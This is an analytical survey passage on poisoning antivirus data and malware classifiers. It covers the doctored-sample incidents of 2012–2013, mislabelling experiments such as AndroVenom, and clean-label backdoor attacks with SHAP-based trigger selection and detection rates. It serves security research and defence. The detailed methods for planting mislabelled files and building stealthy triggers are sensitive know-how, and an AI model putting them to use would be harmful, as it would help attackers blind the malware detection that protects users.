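The first two changes narrow a signature until it matches only the file being analysed. A vendor cannot protect a classifier that way, because classifiers are trained to recognise files they have not seen. Attesting where samples came from and giving less credit to other companies' detections would also be useful for training data, but these measures take time. *Weaponized Antivirus* notes that a vendor unable to trust its partners' verdicts has to recheck the files with its own researchers, and that criminals might welcome the slower sharing as a side benefit. An attacker could therefore increase customers' exposure to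 new malware without causing any false positives.

Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly AVG's chief technology officer, told Reuters that AVG had also received doctored samples, which came in waves, usually four a year, for about four years. The last wave came in early 2013, and he said they stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine. The filters may have deterred the attacker, or the attacker may have lost interest. Avast employees found a large range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions of the software. A false positive on a network driver can cut a computer off from the internet, so the choice of files suggests that whoever doctored them wanted to cause disruption. Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, suspected that well-equipped malware writers were having fun at the industry's expense.

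Neither executive gave a count of files or affected customers. But both, like Batchelder, spoke to Reuters in April 2015, four months before it published its accusation against Kaspersky. Including Kaspersky, four companies reported doctored copies of harmless files in overlapping years, which leaves little doubt that someone was planting them.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

The Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, August 2015) reported that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files. It relied on two anonymous former employees who said they belonged to a small group that knew of the operation. They claimed that it had gone on intermittently for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

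According to the two sources, Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish rivals he thought were copying his software. Company researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how competitors' products detected malware. Engineers then injected bad code into an important, widely used program and sent the doctored file anonymously to VirusTotal. Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its detections. The sources would not describe any specific attack in detail.

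Kaspersky told Reuters that it had never run a secret campaign against competitors and had itself been a victim in 2012. Reuters said in the same story that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack. Batchelder declined to comment on any role Kaspersky might have played. He had earlier told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because his concern was for the industry, whose systems depended on trust.

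Two weeks later, Reuters described 2009 emails it had seen. In them, Eugene Kaspersky appeared to propose using false positives against AVG, which he accused of poaching his staff. He also appeared to claim that his own company had successfully used the method on a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. A former employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies told Reuters, also anonymously, that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of its own detections and that Jiangmin's customers had suffered when Jiangmin copied them. Reuters noted that the emails did not confirm an attack on AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

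The accusation remains unproven. The two former employees described a technique very close to the one used against Microsoft, but Batchelder and Jia had presented that attack at an industry conference in 2013, so the similarity is not evidence of inside knowledge. The emails, if genuine, are evidence that the company had used such a trick in China in 2002 and 2003, and that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to use it against AVG in 2009. They do not show that his company then attacked AVG, and nothing Reuters quoted from them concerns the files sent to Microsoft. The timing of AVG's waves of doctored files is consistent with the accusation, but another attacker could have sent them. Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend a rival, told Krebs he was not convinced that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked other companies, and he questioned the timing of the story amid worsening relations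 between the United States and Russia.

The companies that met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to share findings did not identify the attacker either. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some participants suspected another antivirus vendor, while others suspected a powerful malware author who was studying how to avoid detection. Kaspersky Lab later told Reuters that it did not believe any antivirus vendor was responsible.

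### Broken ransomware and false spam reports

AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, summarises a later case in which the planted files came from real malware. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had created them from one original file with a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Many of the variants did not run.

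MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, lists the case as data poisoning. According to its entry, several vendors began to classify the files as members of the ransomware family even though most of the files would not run, and the files poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. The contributor keithmanville (2020) added the case in December 2020, in *added VirusTotal case-study*, so the uploads happened before then.

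The identical compile times are good evidence that the samples had a common origin, but the evidence of poisoning is much weaker. Neither catalogue compares a classifier before and after training on the files, or names a vendor that trained on them. The label "ransomware" is not clearly wrong for a broken copy of ransomware, although a model trained on many such copies might learn artifacts of the rewriting tool. There is no statement from the uploader, who may have wanted to corrupt training data. But a criminal checking which variants the engines missed, or a curious researcher trying out the tool, would have left much the same traces.

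In *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein (2018) described how Gmail uses several classifiers to catch spam and lets users report mistakes. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. These are the clearest recorded attempts to poison a trained classifier, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for reporting spam as legitimate on that scale. Bursztein did not disclose whether any of the campaigns changed what the filter let through.

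A malware author could likewise report his own programs to antivirus vendors as false positives, though this would be harder than it was for the spammers if an analyst examined each file before changing its label. Bursztein recommended limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data.

### From signatures to classifiers

The incidents of 2012 and 2013 show that outsiders could put files into vendors' shared data, obtain false verdicts on them and cause errors on customers' machines. At Microsoft, the errors came from automatic signature generation. Nobody has shown that a trained malware classifier made any of these errors, and none of the cases includes measurements of a classifier before and after the incident.

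A single crafted file can produce a bad signature, but a classifier learns from its whole training set at once. In a set of ten million files, 300 mislabelled ones would make up 0.003% and might have no measurable effect unless they resembled one another and little else in the data.

False labels enter any training set labelled by vote without extra work by the attacker. Lan and colleagues built AndroVenom, an attack for Android apps, to exploit this. The 2013 files may have entered some training sets in the same way, but nobody seems to have checked.

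### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Surveys of practitioners contain few reports of poisoning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked people who work with AI whether they had encountered attacks on their systems. Two replies, or 1.4%, described poisoning. One was vague, and the other concerned employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Such sabotage is a real threat to a vendor that buys labels, but this case did not involve an outsider planting a file.

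Other papers make poisoning sound more common. Cinà (2022) wrote in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that several sources confirm it already happens in practice, citing a technical survey of the field. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) lists it among the three most common attacks reported against deployed models, but gives no numbers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. But companies' fear of an attack is a poor guide to how often it happens, especially when they have no means of detecting it.

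Detection is the main weakness of the case for rarity. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* cites a finding, apparently from the same survey of organisations, that practitioners are not equipped to protect their systems against such attacks, detect them or respond. Let *p* be the share of organisations that attackers have poisoned, and *q* the chance that a poisoned organisation notices and reports it. A survey can then measure only

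reported share = *p* × *q*.

With a reported share of 1.4%, *p* is 1.4% if every victim notices, but 14% if only one in ten does. The survey result is consistent with both values. The survey also covered people in many kinds of business, whereas antivirus vendors have more enemies than most companies and more staff trained to spot them.

For a vendor, *q* depends heavily on the attacker's goal. When Microsoft's product quarantined printer software, customers complained at once, but Kaspersky had received doctored files for months before it discovered them through false positives. A backdoor might go unnoticed, since a few extra missed detections would be lost among the many that every vendor already has. In all the confirmed errors in the antivirus cases, products flagged harmless files as malicious. This may be because attackers tried nothing else or because vendors noticed nothing else.

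Still, the lack of reported backdoors is not evidence that hidden ones exist. A criminal who can get a malicious program past the current model by repackaging it has little reason to plant files and wait for a retraining. Vendors also became more careful after 2013. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to trust a competitor's verdict. These cases suggest that attempts to mislead vendors were common for several years. Successful poisoning of a malware classifier is plausible, but none of these cases confirms it. The newest case dates from 2020 at the latest, so they are a poor guide to what attackers are doing in 2026.

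A vendor could learn more by searching its own records for planted files, though the results may be unclear. During the second wave of 2013, Batchelder and Jia searched the previous three months of Microsoft's data for signs that somebody had already used its products to attack a chosen program. They found six suspicious events but could not determine whether any of them was such an attack. They also monitored the telemetry that reached Microsoft through Tor, which came from about one in 100,000 of the computers running its products, and found nothing. That check would have missed false telemetry sent over an ordinary connection.

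## Making harmless files count as malware in the training data

The evidence on how mislabelled files affect a classifier comes from experiments. The resulting errors depend less on how many files are mislabelled than on where those files lie relative to the rest of the training data.

### How a few wrong labels move the boundary

A hypothetical classifier uses a single feature, the number of permissions an app requests, and flags every app at or above some cutoff. Its training set contains 1,000 malicious apps, which each request 20 or more permissions, and 1,000 harmless ones. Three of the harmless apps are successive versions of one messaging program and request 14 permissions each, while the rest request ten or fewer. Any cutoff from 15 to 20 classifies the whole set correctly.

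An attacker now plants five altered copies of the messaging program, which still request 14 permissions but are labelled "malicious". The classifier makes five errors on its training data with a cutoff of 15 to 20, one for each planted copy, but only three with a cutoff of 11 to 14, one for each genuine version. An algorithm that minimises errors will therefore lower the cutoff, and the classifier will flag the next genuine version of the program. The planted files make up 0.25% of the training set. No other app requests between 11 and 14 permissions, so the results for all other apps stay the same.

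Mislabelling five other harmless apps at random would almost certainly have had no effect. They would have been surrounded by hundreds of correctly labelled apps, so lowering the cutoff enough to flag them as malware would have created many more errors than it removed.

The vendor's alarm threshold also matters a great deal. Suppose the classifier's score is the share of malicious labels among training files with the same feature values. With *h* genuine copies and *m* planted ones, the score is *m* / (*m* + *h*), which exceeds a threshold θ when

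*m* > *h* × θ / (1 − θ).

With three genuine copies of the program in the training set, the attacker needs four planted files to pass a threshold of 50%, 28 to pass 90% and 298 to pass 99%. This attack is harder against a vendor that tolerates very few false positives or already holds many genuine copies. The size of the rest of the training set makes no difference in this simple model.

### How AndroVenom obtains the label

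The attacker has to change antivirus engines' verdicts on a file while leaving its features nearly unchanged. For AndroVenom, Lan and colleagues chose small malicious files that more than 20 engines on VirusTotal already recognised and assigned to a clear malware family. They kept only file types that also occur in at least 85% of harmless apps, so that an analyst opening an altered app would be less likely to notice anything odd. The final ten files range from 22 bytes to about 4.5 kilobytes. They added one to each harmless app, in a part of the package that common feature extractors do not read.

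The alteration is easy to automate. It requires unpacking and rebuilding the app. This worked for 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps, and the median app grew by about 1.4%.

Lan and colleagues then uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines. (The paper's introduction gives the average as 20, but the experiment's result was 13.) As a control, they uploaded all 20,284 apps rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them, so the detections came from the added file rather than the rebuilding. To avoid contaminating other people's datasets, they marked the 160 apps as synthetic and later had VirusTotal delete them.

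Thirteen detections are enough to label a file as malware under most of the voting rules researchers use, including a threshold of four engines, but not under a rule requiring half of the engines.

A second test ran 14 phone antivirus products without an internet connection so that no samples could leak. Nine of them worked, and at least one of the nine flagged every altered app that the researchers could install. Lan and colleagues give the average detection rate as 2%, which cannot be right, because one product in nine is 11%. They may have meant two products rather than 2%. In that case, a vote among the nine with a threshold of four would usually have produced the correct label.

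### Why the engines are not simply wrong

An engine that flags an altered app has matched its signature correctly, because the app does contain a known malicious file, and a cautious user might well want to know that. But the app behaves as it did before, so it is wrong to label the whole program "malicious". The crafted files of 2013 also exploited this difference between matching a signature and being malicious.

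Which description is better makes little difference to training, because the features, such as permissions and program calls, all come from the harmless part of the app. Even if every analyst agreed that the altered file should be flagged, the training example would still pair a harmless app's feature values with the label "malicious". The features don't include the evidence behind the label, so the classifier learns to associate the label with the features it is given.

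### What 328 mislabelled apps do to detection

Lan and colleagues measured the effect on 41,098 Android apps, about half of them malware from 196 families. They trained on a random 80% of the apps and tested on the rest, repeating the split ten times. One per cent of the training set is 328 files.

They used three sets of features from earlier research:

- Drebin records which permissions, program calls and network addresses an app contains, as a long list of yes-or-no values.
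- MaMaDroid records how often one type of system call follows another.
- MalScan maps which functions in the program call which others and measures how central each function is.

The researchers simulated the attack by changing the labels of randomly chosen harmless apps in the training set from "benign" to "malicious", instead of sending thousands more altered apps to VirusTotal. This is a fair shortcut if the extractors cannot detect the alteration, but it assumes that the vendor collects every planted app and that every label flips.

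The mislabelled apps raise the scores of other harmless apps. The vendor then has to raise its alarm threshold to keep false positives at the same level, which lets more malware through. The table shows the percentage of malware detected when the threshold allows 0.1% false positives.

| Features and model | No poisoning | 328 files (1%) | 1,643 files (5%) | 6,575 files (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
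| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

According to the introduction, poisoning 1% of the training set can lower detection by 15% when few false positives are allowed. Lan and colleagues repeat this claim in the 2026 journal version, but the figure does not appear in the results. At 1% poisoning, the five losses range from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and four are below four points. With 1% false positives allowed, no model lost more than two points.

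Even the 11.6-point loss is uncertain. The test sets held about 4,150 harmless apps, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about four false alarms, and the alarm threshold depends on the few harmless apps that score highest. The neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across splits, both with and without the poisoning. A smaller experiment with 1,000 apps showed a 20-point loss for the neural network after only eight mislabelled files, but it had about 100 harmless test apps, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

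Heavier poisoning clearly does damage, but an attacker would have to plant millions of files to make up 5% of a large vendor's training set. Even at that level, the decision trees, which were the best of the five models and are a common choice for malware classifiers, lost only seven points.

### Five files against one app

In the second experiment, which resembles the messaging example, Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok and added between five and 1,000 variants of it to the training set, all labelled malicious. In a real attack, the variants would be copies of the app with extra code that never runs, added to make them differ slightly from one another. The researchers instead changed the feature values directly, adding one feature to each Drebin variant and increasing one value by 0.1 in each MaMaDroid or MalScan variant.

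Five variants make up 0.015% of the training set. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the retrained model flagged the genuine TikTok app.

| Features and model | 5 files, 1% false positives | 5 files, 0.1% false positives | 100 files, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Drebin, decision trees | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Drebin, neural network | 80 | 60 | 30 |
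| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| MalScan, random forest | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Five files are therefore enough for most of these models at a threshold that no antivirus company would accept for its customers. At the stricter threshold, the decision trees needed 500 variants before they flagged TikTok in every run, and the linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000 variants in the training set. For the random forests, five files were still enough most of the time. Lan and colleagues did not test commercial thresholds, which are far stricter than 0.1%.

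Detection of other malware changed only slightly and inconsistently, so a vendor comparing overall scores before release would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Testing the classifier on the genuine TikTok app would have revealed the error, and any vendor's collection of known clean files presumably includes an app that popular. It may not include a small developer's accounting program, which makes such a program a much easier target than TikTok.

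### Windows programs without a blind spot

AndroVenom works because the feature extractors ignore part of the app. Yang and colleagues point out that a vendor could defeat it by reading that part too. Their own attack, on Windows programs, doesn't depend on the extractors ignoring part of the file. They take short byte sequences from malware and insert them into a harmless file, which makes engines flag it. The attack relies on the insertion being too small to change the file's features much.

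In a test on VirusTotal, the average number of detections for 30 harmless programs rose from zero to 25.9 after the insertion. When Yang and colleagues tested 13 engines separately, they found no effective sequence for three of them, and the sequences for two others worked on only about half of the files.

The researchers then trained eight kinds of classifier on about 169,000 files, adding 100 mislabelled variants of each target program. On average, the classifiers flagged 87.5% of the 30 harmless targets as malware. With only five variants of each, they flagged 58%. Average F1 on clean test files barely changed, from 97.43% to 97.37%.

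The 0.06% in the paper's abstract refers to 100 files in the training set. But the researchers planted variants of 60 targets at once, half of them malware, which brought the total to 3.7%. A test with a single harmless target, the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product, better shows the effect of so few files. All eight classifiers flagged the program when the training set contained 100 variants of it, and six did when it contained five.

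The labelling rule in this experiment also favoured the attacker, because a file counted as malicious if any one of the 13 engines flagged it. Yang and colleagues call the rule conservative, which is true for malware disguised as benign, since all 13 engines have to miss it. But a single false detection is enough to get a harmless program labelled malicious. The VirusTotal result is stronger evidence, because 25.9 detections would meet nearly any threshold below half the engines. When they altered malware to look benign, it still had 29.4 detections on average, down from 52.4. On that evidence, it is much easier to get a harmless file labelled malicious than to get malware labelled benign.

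### Random flipping and mislabelled malware

In earlier work, *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) measured the effect of random label errors. They trained eight types of model on Windows files, flipping 10% and then 20% of the training labels in both classes. They used 85% of their 216,352 files for training, so these shares come to roughly 18,000 and 37,000 files. A nearest-neighbour model gives a file the majority label of the most similar training files. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 86.6% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 82.2% with 20%. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then 77.6%.

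The other results are hard to interpret. One neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% after the researchers corrupted a tenth of its labels. The decision tree scored 59.7% on test files even with clean labels. About 65% of the collection is malware, so a program that labelled every file malicious would have scored higher. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that several models were overfitted, meaning they had memorised their training files and did badly on new ones. The study is reasonable evidence that mass mislabelling does harm, but its ranking of the eight models deserves little weight.

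*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports much greater damage from a much smaller share of wrong labels. The experiment labelled as benign malware files that automatic tools had altered to evade a classifier. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of similar altered malware that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. F1 on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996.

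The same tools produced the planted files and the malware that escaped detection, so the two resembled each other. This probably explains most of the difference from flipping labels at random, since the wrong labels were concentrated on files like those the attacker wanted to get past the classifier. The collection was also unusually uniform. It covered 17 malware families, and the unpoisoned classifier trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in a second, more varied collection. A classifier trained on that second collection missed 72.9% of altered malware even before poisoning, so the attack had less room to increase the share missed.

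In the same experiments, mislabelling a fifth or more of the altered files in the uniform collection made the classifier worse at detecting such files at every poisoning level. When a tenth or fewer were mislabelled, the altered files generally helped the classifier. A vendor can therefore benefit from training on evasive malware even if some labels are wrong, but it needs to get most of them right.

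Poisoned files can do some damage even when their labels are correct. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless programs until a classifier classified them as malware, then added them to a training set with their correct labels. At 10% contamination and a 1% false positive rate, the retrained model detected 83.9% of malware. With altered malware in place of the harmless programs, it detected 86.1%. The difference is small for so much planted data, and in tests of single tools some contaminated models did slightly better than the clean one.

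### Who gains from a false positive

A false positive does not let anyone's malware in directly, so the attacker needs another reason to want one. A competitor might want a rival's program blocked. Its gain depends on how long the error lasts:

lost installations = daily installations × share of devices running the product × days until correction.

If a program is installed 50,000 times a day and the antivirus product that wrongly flags it runs on a tenth of devices, the developer loses 2,500 installations if the error is corrected after half a day and 150,000 if it lasts a month. Microsoft corrected the cases it published within about half a day, but in those cases thousands of affected customers complained. A small developer may have to wait longer, and Lan and colleagues expect some users to avoid a flagged app long after the first alarm. The competitor also takes a considerable legal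 risk for an interruption that may be short.

Lan and colleagues suggest that a government could use the method to censor an app while citing national security. A government that controls its country's networks can often block the app anyway. Poisoning would let it deny responsibility, because the block would look like a foreign company's mistake. The block might also reach users abroad. The paper gives no example of a government doing this.

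Criminals have a different motive, because false alarms can make an intrusion easier. A company whose antivirus product keeps blocking its payroll software may switch the product off or exempt the software's folder from scanning. A false alarm on one essential program is enough for this purpose, and it is easier to cause than a general rise in false alarms. With detection fixed at 95%, the decision trees' false positive rate on Drebin features rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% after 328 mislabelled apps, and to 3.0% after 6,575.

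All these cases harm the vendor. Kozák and Jureček list lost trust in the product and complaints from software companies whose programs it blocks. Reviewing the files also costs money. Lan and colleagues automatically generated more than 20,000 altered apps, and an analyst who handles 80 files a day would need about 250 working days to examine them. An attacker can therefore cost a vendor money even if the vendor catches every planted file.

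### If the vendor does not trust the votes

Both attacks work only if the vendor collects the planted files and accepts the engines' votes as correct labels. Lan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Yang and colleagues also assume that the planted files reach the training set, and they did not test their attack against checks on a file's origin, removal of near-duplicates, later rescans or manual review.

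Trusting a threat feed and its labels only partly forces an attacker to submit more files, without necessarily stopping the attack. If a vendor trains on a random 1% of the feed and takes a fifth of its labels from antivirus engines' votes, an attacker who wants five mislabelled copies in the training set must submit about 5 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 2,500. That is only 0.25% of a day's new files on VirusTotal, but 2,500 near-copies of one program would be easy to find for anyone looking. The attacker needs even more if the training set also includes genuine copies from the developer, which the vendor can label benign without consulting the engines. The altered copies also lack the developer's valid digital signature, so a vendor can exempt the signed original from detection even if its classifier has learned to flag the program as malware.

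Labelling files by similarity, as Kaspersky describes it, would often resist the attack, because an altered copy of a known program would join the genuine one's group and take its label. The method may fail when altered copies arrive before the new genuine versions, as they did in the 2012 case that Kaspersky reported.

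## Backdoors planted through correctly labelled files

A vendor that labels every training file correctly can still train a classifier that lets an attacker's malware through. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the programs the attacker plants are harmless, so engines, sandboxes and analysts correctly label them benign. The attacker gives all of them the same trigger, waits for the vendor to retrain, and then adds the trigger to malware.

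### How a pattern becomes a sign of safety

In a training set of 600,000 files, half of them malicious, an attacker might pick a pattern that only 20 files have, such as an unusual number of sections together with an outdated version number. Ten of the 20 are harmless and ten are malicious, so the pattern doesn't help tell them apart. The attacker then adds the pattern to 500 harmless programs and submits them. Once the vendor has collected them, 510 of the 520 files with the pattern are benign. A classifier that groups files by this pattern will score the whole group at about 2% malicious, including any malware the attacker later releases with the same pattern.

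The vendor's tests are unlikely to reveal the change. Among 200,000 ordinary test files, about seven would have the pattern by chance, and three or four of those would be malicious. If the retrained model missed all of them, its accuracy would fall by about 0.002 percentage points.

The attacker wants a backdoored model that gives ordinary files the same labels as the clean model but labels any malware with the trigger as benign. Severi and colleagues add a third condition, *F*(*x*_b) = malicious, meaning that the clean model *F* still detects *x*_b, the malware with the trigger.

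An attack counts as a backdoor rather than evasion only if a clean model, trained without the planted files, still detects the altered malware. If the clean model also missed it, the attacker would have gained nothing by planting the files.

The example leaves out the main obstacle. A planted program is harmless and mostly looks harmless, so the model can usually classify it correctly without using the trigger, and training on it changes very little. Many classifiers learn by reducing the log loss, which for a harmless file is

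loss = −ln(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that the file is malicious. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's raw score is simply *p*. A harmless file that the model scores at 0.60 therefore pushes the score down 30 times as hard as one that it scores at 0.02.

Attackers can respond by building the trigger from features that already strongly influence the model's decisions. They can also plant harmless files that resemble malware, because the model gets more of those wrong and so learns more from them. But if a harmless file looks so suspicious that antivirus engines label it malicious, the classifier learns to flag the trigger, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

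### Choosing the trigger

To find influential features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features. The contributions add up to the raw score:

*s*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is a baseline, *M* is the number of features and φⱼ is the contribution of feature *j*. Positive contributions push the file towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign". Suppose a malicious file has a score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. If a trigger changes a few features and lowers their combined contribution by 4, the score becomes −1 and the probability 27%.

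Adding up the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over all files shows how much the feature affects the model's predictions overall. Adding the values with their signs shows which class the feature usually pushes predictions towards.

The attacker also has to choose a value for each feature. If the value is rare, the planted files largely determine what the model learns about it, because hardly any other training files have it. But a few thousand files that share a rare value are conspicuous. If the value is common, the planted files blend in, but the many genuine files with the same value weaken their influence on the model. Severi and colleagues tried the rarest values and, as a compromise, common values with SHAP contributions close to zero.

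They also designed a stealthier method that builds the trigger from a combination of feature values found in real harmless software. It picks the feature that leans most towards "benign" and a common benign value for it, discards all files without that value, and repeats this on the remaining files. Triggers of up to 32 features built this way still matched hundreds or thousands of genuine files. When the researchers chose each value independently, no genuine file matched the trigger after three or four features.

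A vendor that discarded every file with such a combination would lose genuine benign software from its training set. The backdoor also causes few visible errors on ordinary files, because most genuine files with the combination are benign.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* treats choosing values as a separate design decision from choosing features. It also compares planting the trigger in random harmless files with planting it in harmless files that resemble malware.

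### The experiment on EMBER

Most later work on malware backdoors builds on the experiment by Severi and colleagues. They used the 600,000 labelled training files in EMBER, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 features. One of their two target models was LightGBM, an ensemble of 100 decision trees. The table shows the percentage of triggered malware that LightGBM still detected when the trigger covered eight features. Each figure is an average over five runs. Detection before the attack was 100% because the researchers counted only malware that the clean model caught.

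| Planted files | Common, neutral values | Rarest values | Combination from real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 30.9% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 10.1% | 20.6% | 37.3% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 23.7% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 0.04% | 1.9% | 17.8% |

With 6,000 planted files, the best trigger reduced detection from 100% to under 3%. Accuracy on ordinary test files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the false positive rate was 1.16%, compared with 1.12% for the clean model, so a vendor looking at these two measures would have released the poisoned model.

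Detection falls steadily down each column, which also shows that the planted files caused most of the drop. If the trigger by itself had made malware look benign, detection would have been equally low with 1,500 planted files and with 12,000.

The combination taken from real software was the weakest trigger at eight features. But with 16 features and only 1,500 planted files, it cut detection to 0.8%, lower than either of the other methods. An attacker who can change enough features can therefore stay hidden without losing much effectiveness.

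The other target, a neural network, was harder to attack. With 6,000 planted files and a 32-feature trigger taken from real software, the network still detected 5% of triggered malware, and detection fell below 1% only with 128 features. Planting more files did not always help the attacker. With a 16-feature trigger made of common, neutral values, detection rose from 21% to 54% as planted files increased from 3,000 to 12,000. Severi and colleagues report that trigger size mattered more for this model than the number of planted files.

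The clean neural network also mistook most harmless files with an independently chosen trigger for malware. If the engines that supply the labels made the same mistake, the files would enter the training set as malware and the attack would fail. The combination taken from real software avoided this problem almost entirely.

### Real files and less knowledge

The figure of under 3% assumes that the attacker can set any of the 2,351 features to any value found in harmless files, which is not possible in a real program. EMBER computes 2,316 of its features by hashing, which condenses long lists, such as the text strings in a file, into a fixed number of counts. It is extremely difficult to edit a program to produce chosen counts. Of the remaining 35 features, an attacker can change only 17 without affecting others.

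With those 17 features and 6,000 planted files, the attack was much weaker. An attacker who could only query the model reduced detection of triggered malware to 45% on average. One who had to design the trigger on a substitute model reduced it to about 55% for the decision trees and 57% for the neural network.

The paper's figures for better-informed attackers are inconsistent. Its table of defences gives 56% detection for an attacker with full access to the decision trees, which would make that attacker less successful than the one who could only query them. The table may report single runs while the text reports averages, but either way the model still detected roughly half of the triggered malware.

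The weakest attacker tested is probably the most realistic. He could change only the 17 features, had a fifth of the training data, worked from a substitute model and used the stealthier kind of trigger. Detection fell by about 11 percentage points when he planted 1% of the training set, and by about 40 points when he planted 4%, or 24,000 files. A criminal could find the larger attack useful, since about four in ten of his files would get past a model that used to catch them all, but the model would still catch the rest.

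All of these attackers knew which features the model used, which Severi and colleagues list as a limitation. Some features are easy to guess because they follow from the structure of a Windows program, but vendors don't publish their full feature lists, and a trigger built from features that the product ignores won't work.

The altered programs also have to work. The researchers built a tool to add the trigger to real Windows files and tested it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones. The tool added the decision-tree trigger to 75 of the harmless files, and a sandbox classified all 75 as benign. Only 47 of the malicious files could be given the trigger and still behave maliciously in the sandbox. Most failures occurred because a file was already larger than the trigger required. Two commercial antivirus engines, ESET and Norton, classified all the altered harmless files as they had before,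 so this small test supports the assumption that poisoned files would be labelled correctly.

The method also worked on PDF and Android files, using a 30-feature trigger that left the files working. Detection of malware carrying the trigger fell to 21% for a PDF classifier when planted files made up 1.5% of its training set, and to 43% for an Android classifier when they made up 2%.

### Protecting one family or one file

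A backdoor that works for any malware also protects the attacker's competitors, and it gives the vendor more chances to notice it. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed one that works only for the attacker's own malware family. Programs by the same author tend to share features, so the attacker searches for a trigger that makes the classifier label a file benign only if the file also has those features.

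The algorithm searches for a trigger *m*, a list of features to switch on, that minimises

λ₁·L(own malware + *m*, benign) + λ₂·L(other malware + *m*, malicious) + λ₃·L(harmless files + *m*, benign) + λ₄·|*m*|,

where L measures how far the model's output is from the stated label and |*m*| is the size of the trigger. The weights λ set the priorities. The researchers gave protecting the attacker's own malware five times the weight of either of the other two classification goals. The best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which itself depends on the trigger, so the algorithm alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the model. The attacker then plants the trigger in harmless apps only.

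The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The researchers trained a small neural network on about two thirds of the apps, and planted apps made up 0.1% of that training set, or about 100. They repeated the attack for ten families. The trigger got between 74% and 98% of the attacker's own malware past the poisoned model, counting only files that the clean model detected. The poisoned model's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 0.92 and 0.93, about the same as without poisoning.

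The backdoor was not fully selective. Malware from other families also evaded the classifier when it had the trigger, in 9% of cases for the most selective trigger and 66% for the least selective. Selection failed mainly for families that resembled other malware and so had few distinctive features for the trigger to complete.

This attack needed far fewer files than the one on EMBER and also survived several restrictions, which the researchers tested on three of the families:

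- With a tenth of the training data to design the trigger, the success rates were 95%, 75% and 49%.
- When the vendor already had two thirds of the family's files with correct malicious labels, the attack still succeeded in at least 88% of cases.
- The researchers also built triggers from pieces of working code taken from harmless apps. Such code was available for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and inserting it switches on other features as a side effect. With these side effects included, the success rates were between 79% and 93%.

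These results assume conditions that favour the attacker. Yang, Chen and colleagues split the apps at random instead of by date to keep concept drift out of the experiment, so the attacker's new malware resembled the malware he had used to design the trigger. A real attacker has to design the trigger before the vendor retrains and use it afterwards, and his malware may have changed by then.

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that protects a single malicious file from detection. The trigger is three extra sections that change a program's features but not its behaviour. The attacker adds them to the malicious file and to the harmless files whose features are closest to its own. These harmless files resemble malware more than most do, so the model should learn more from them.

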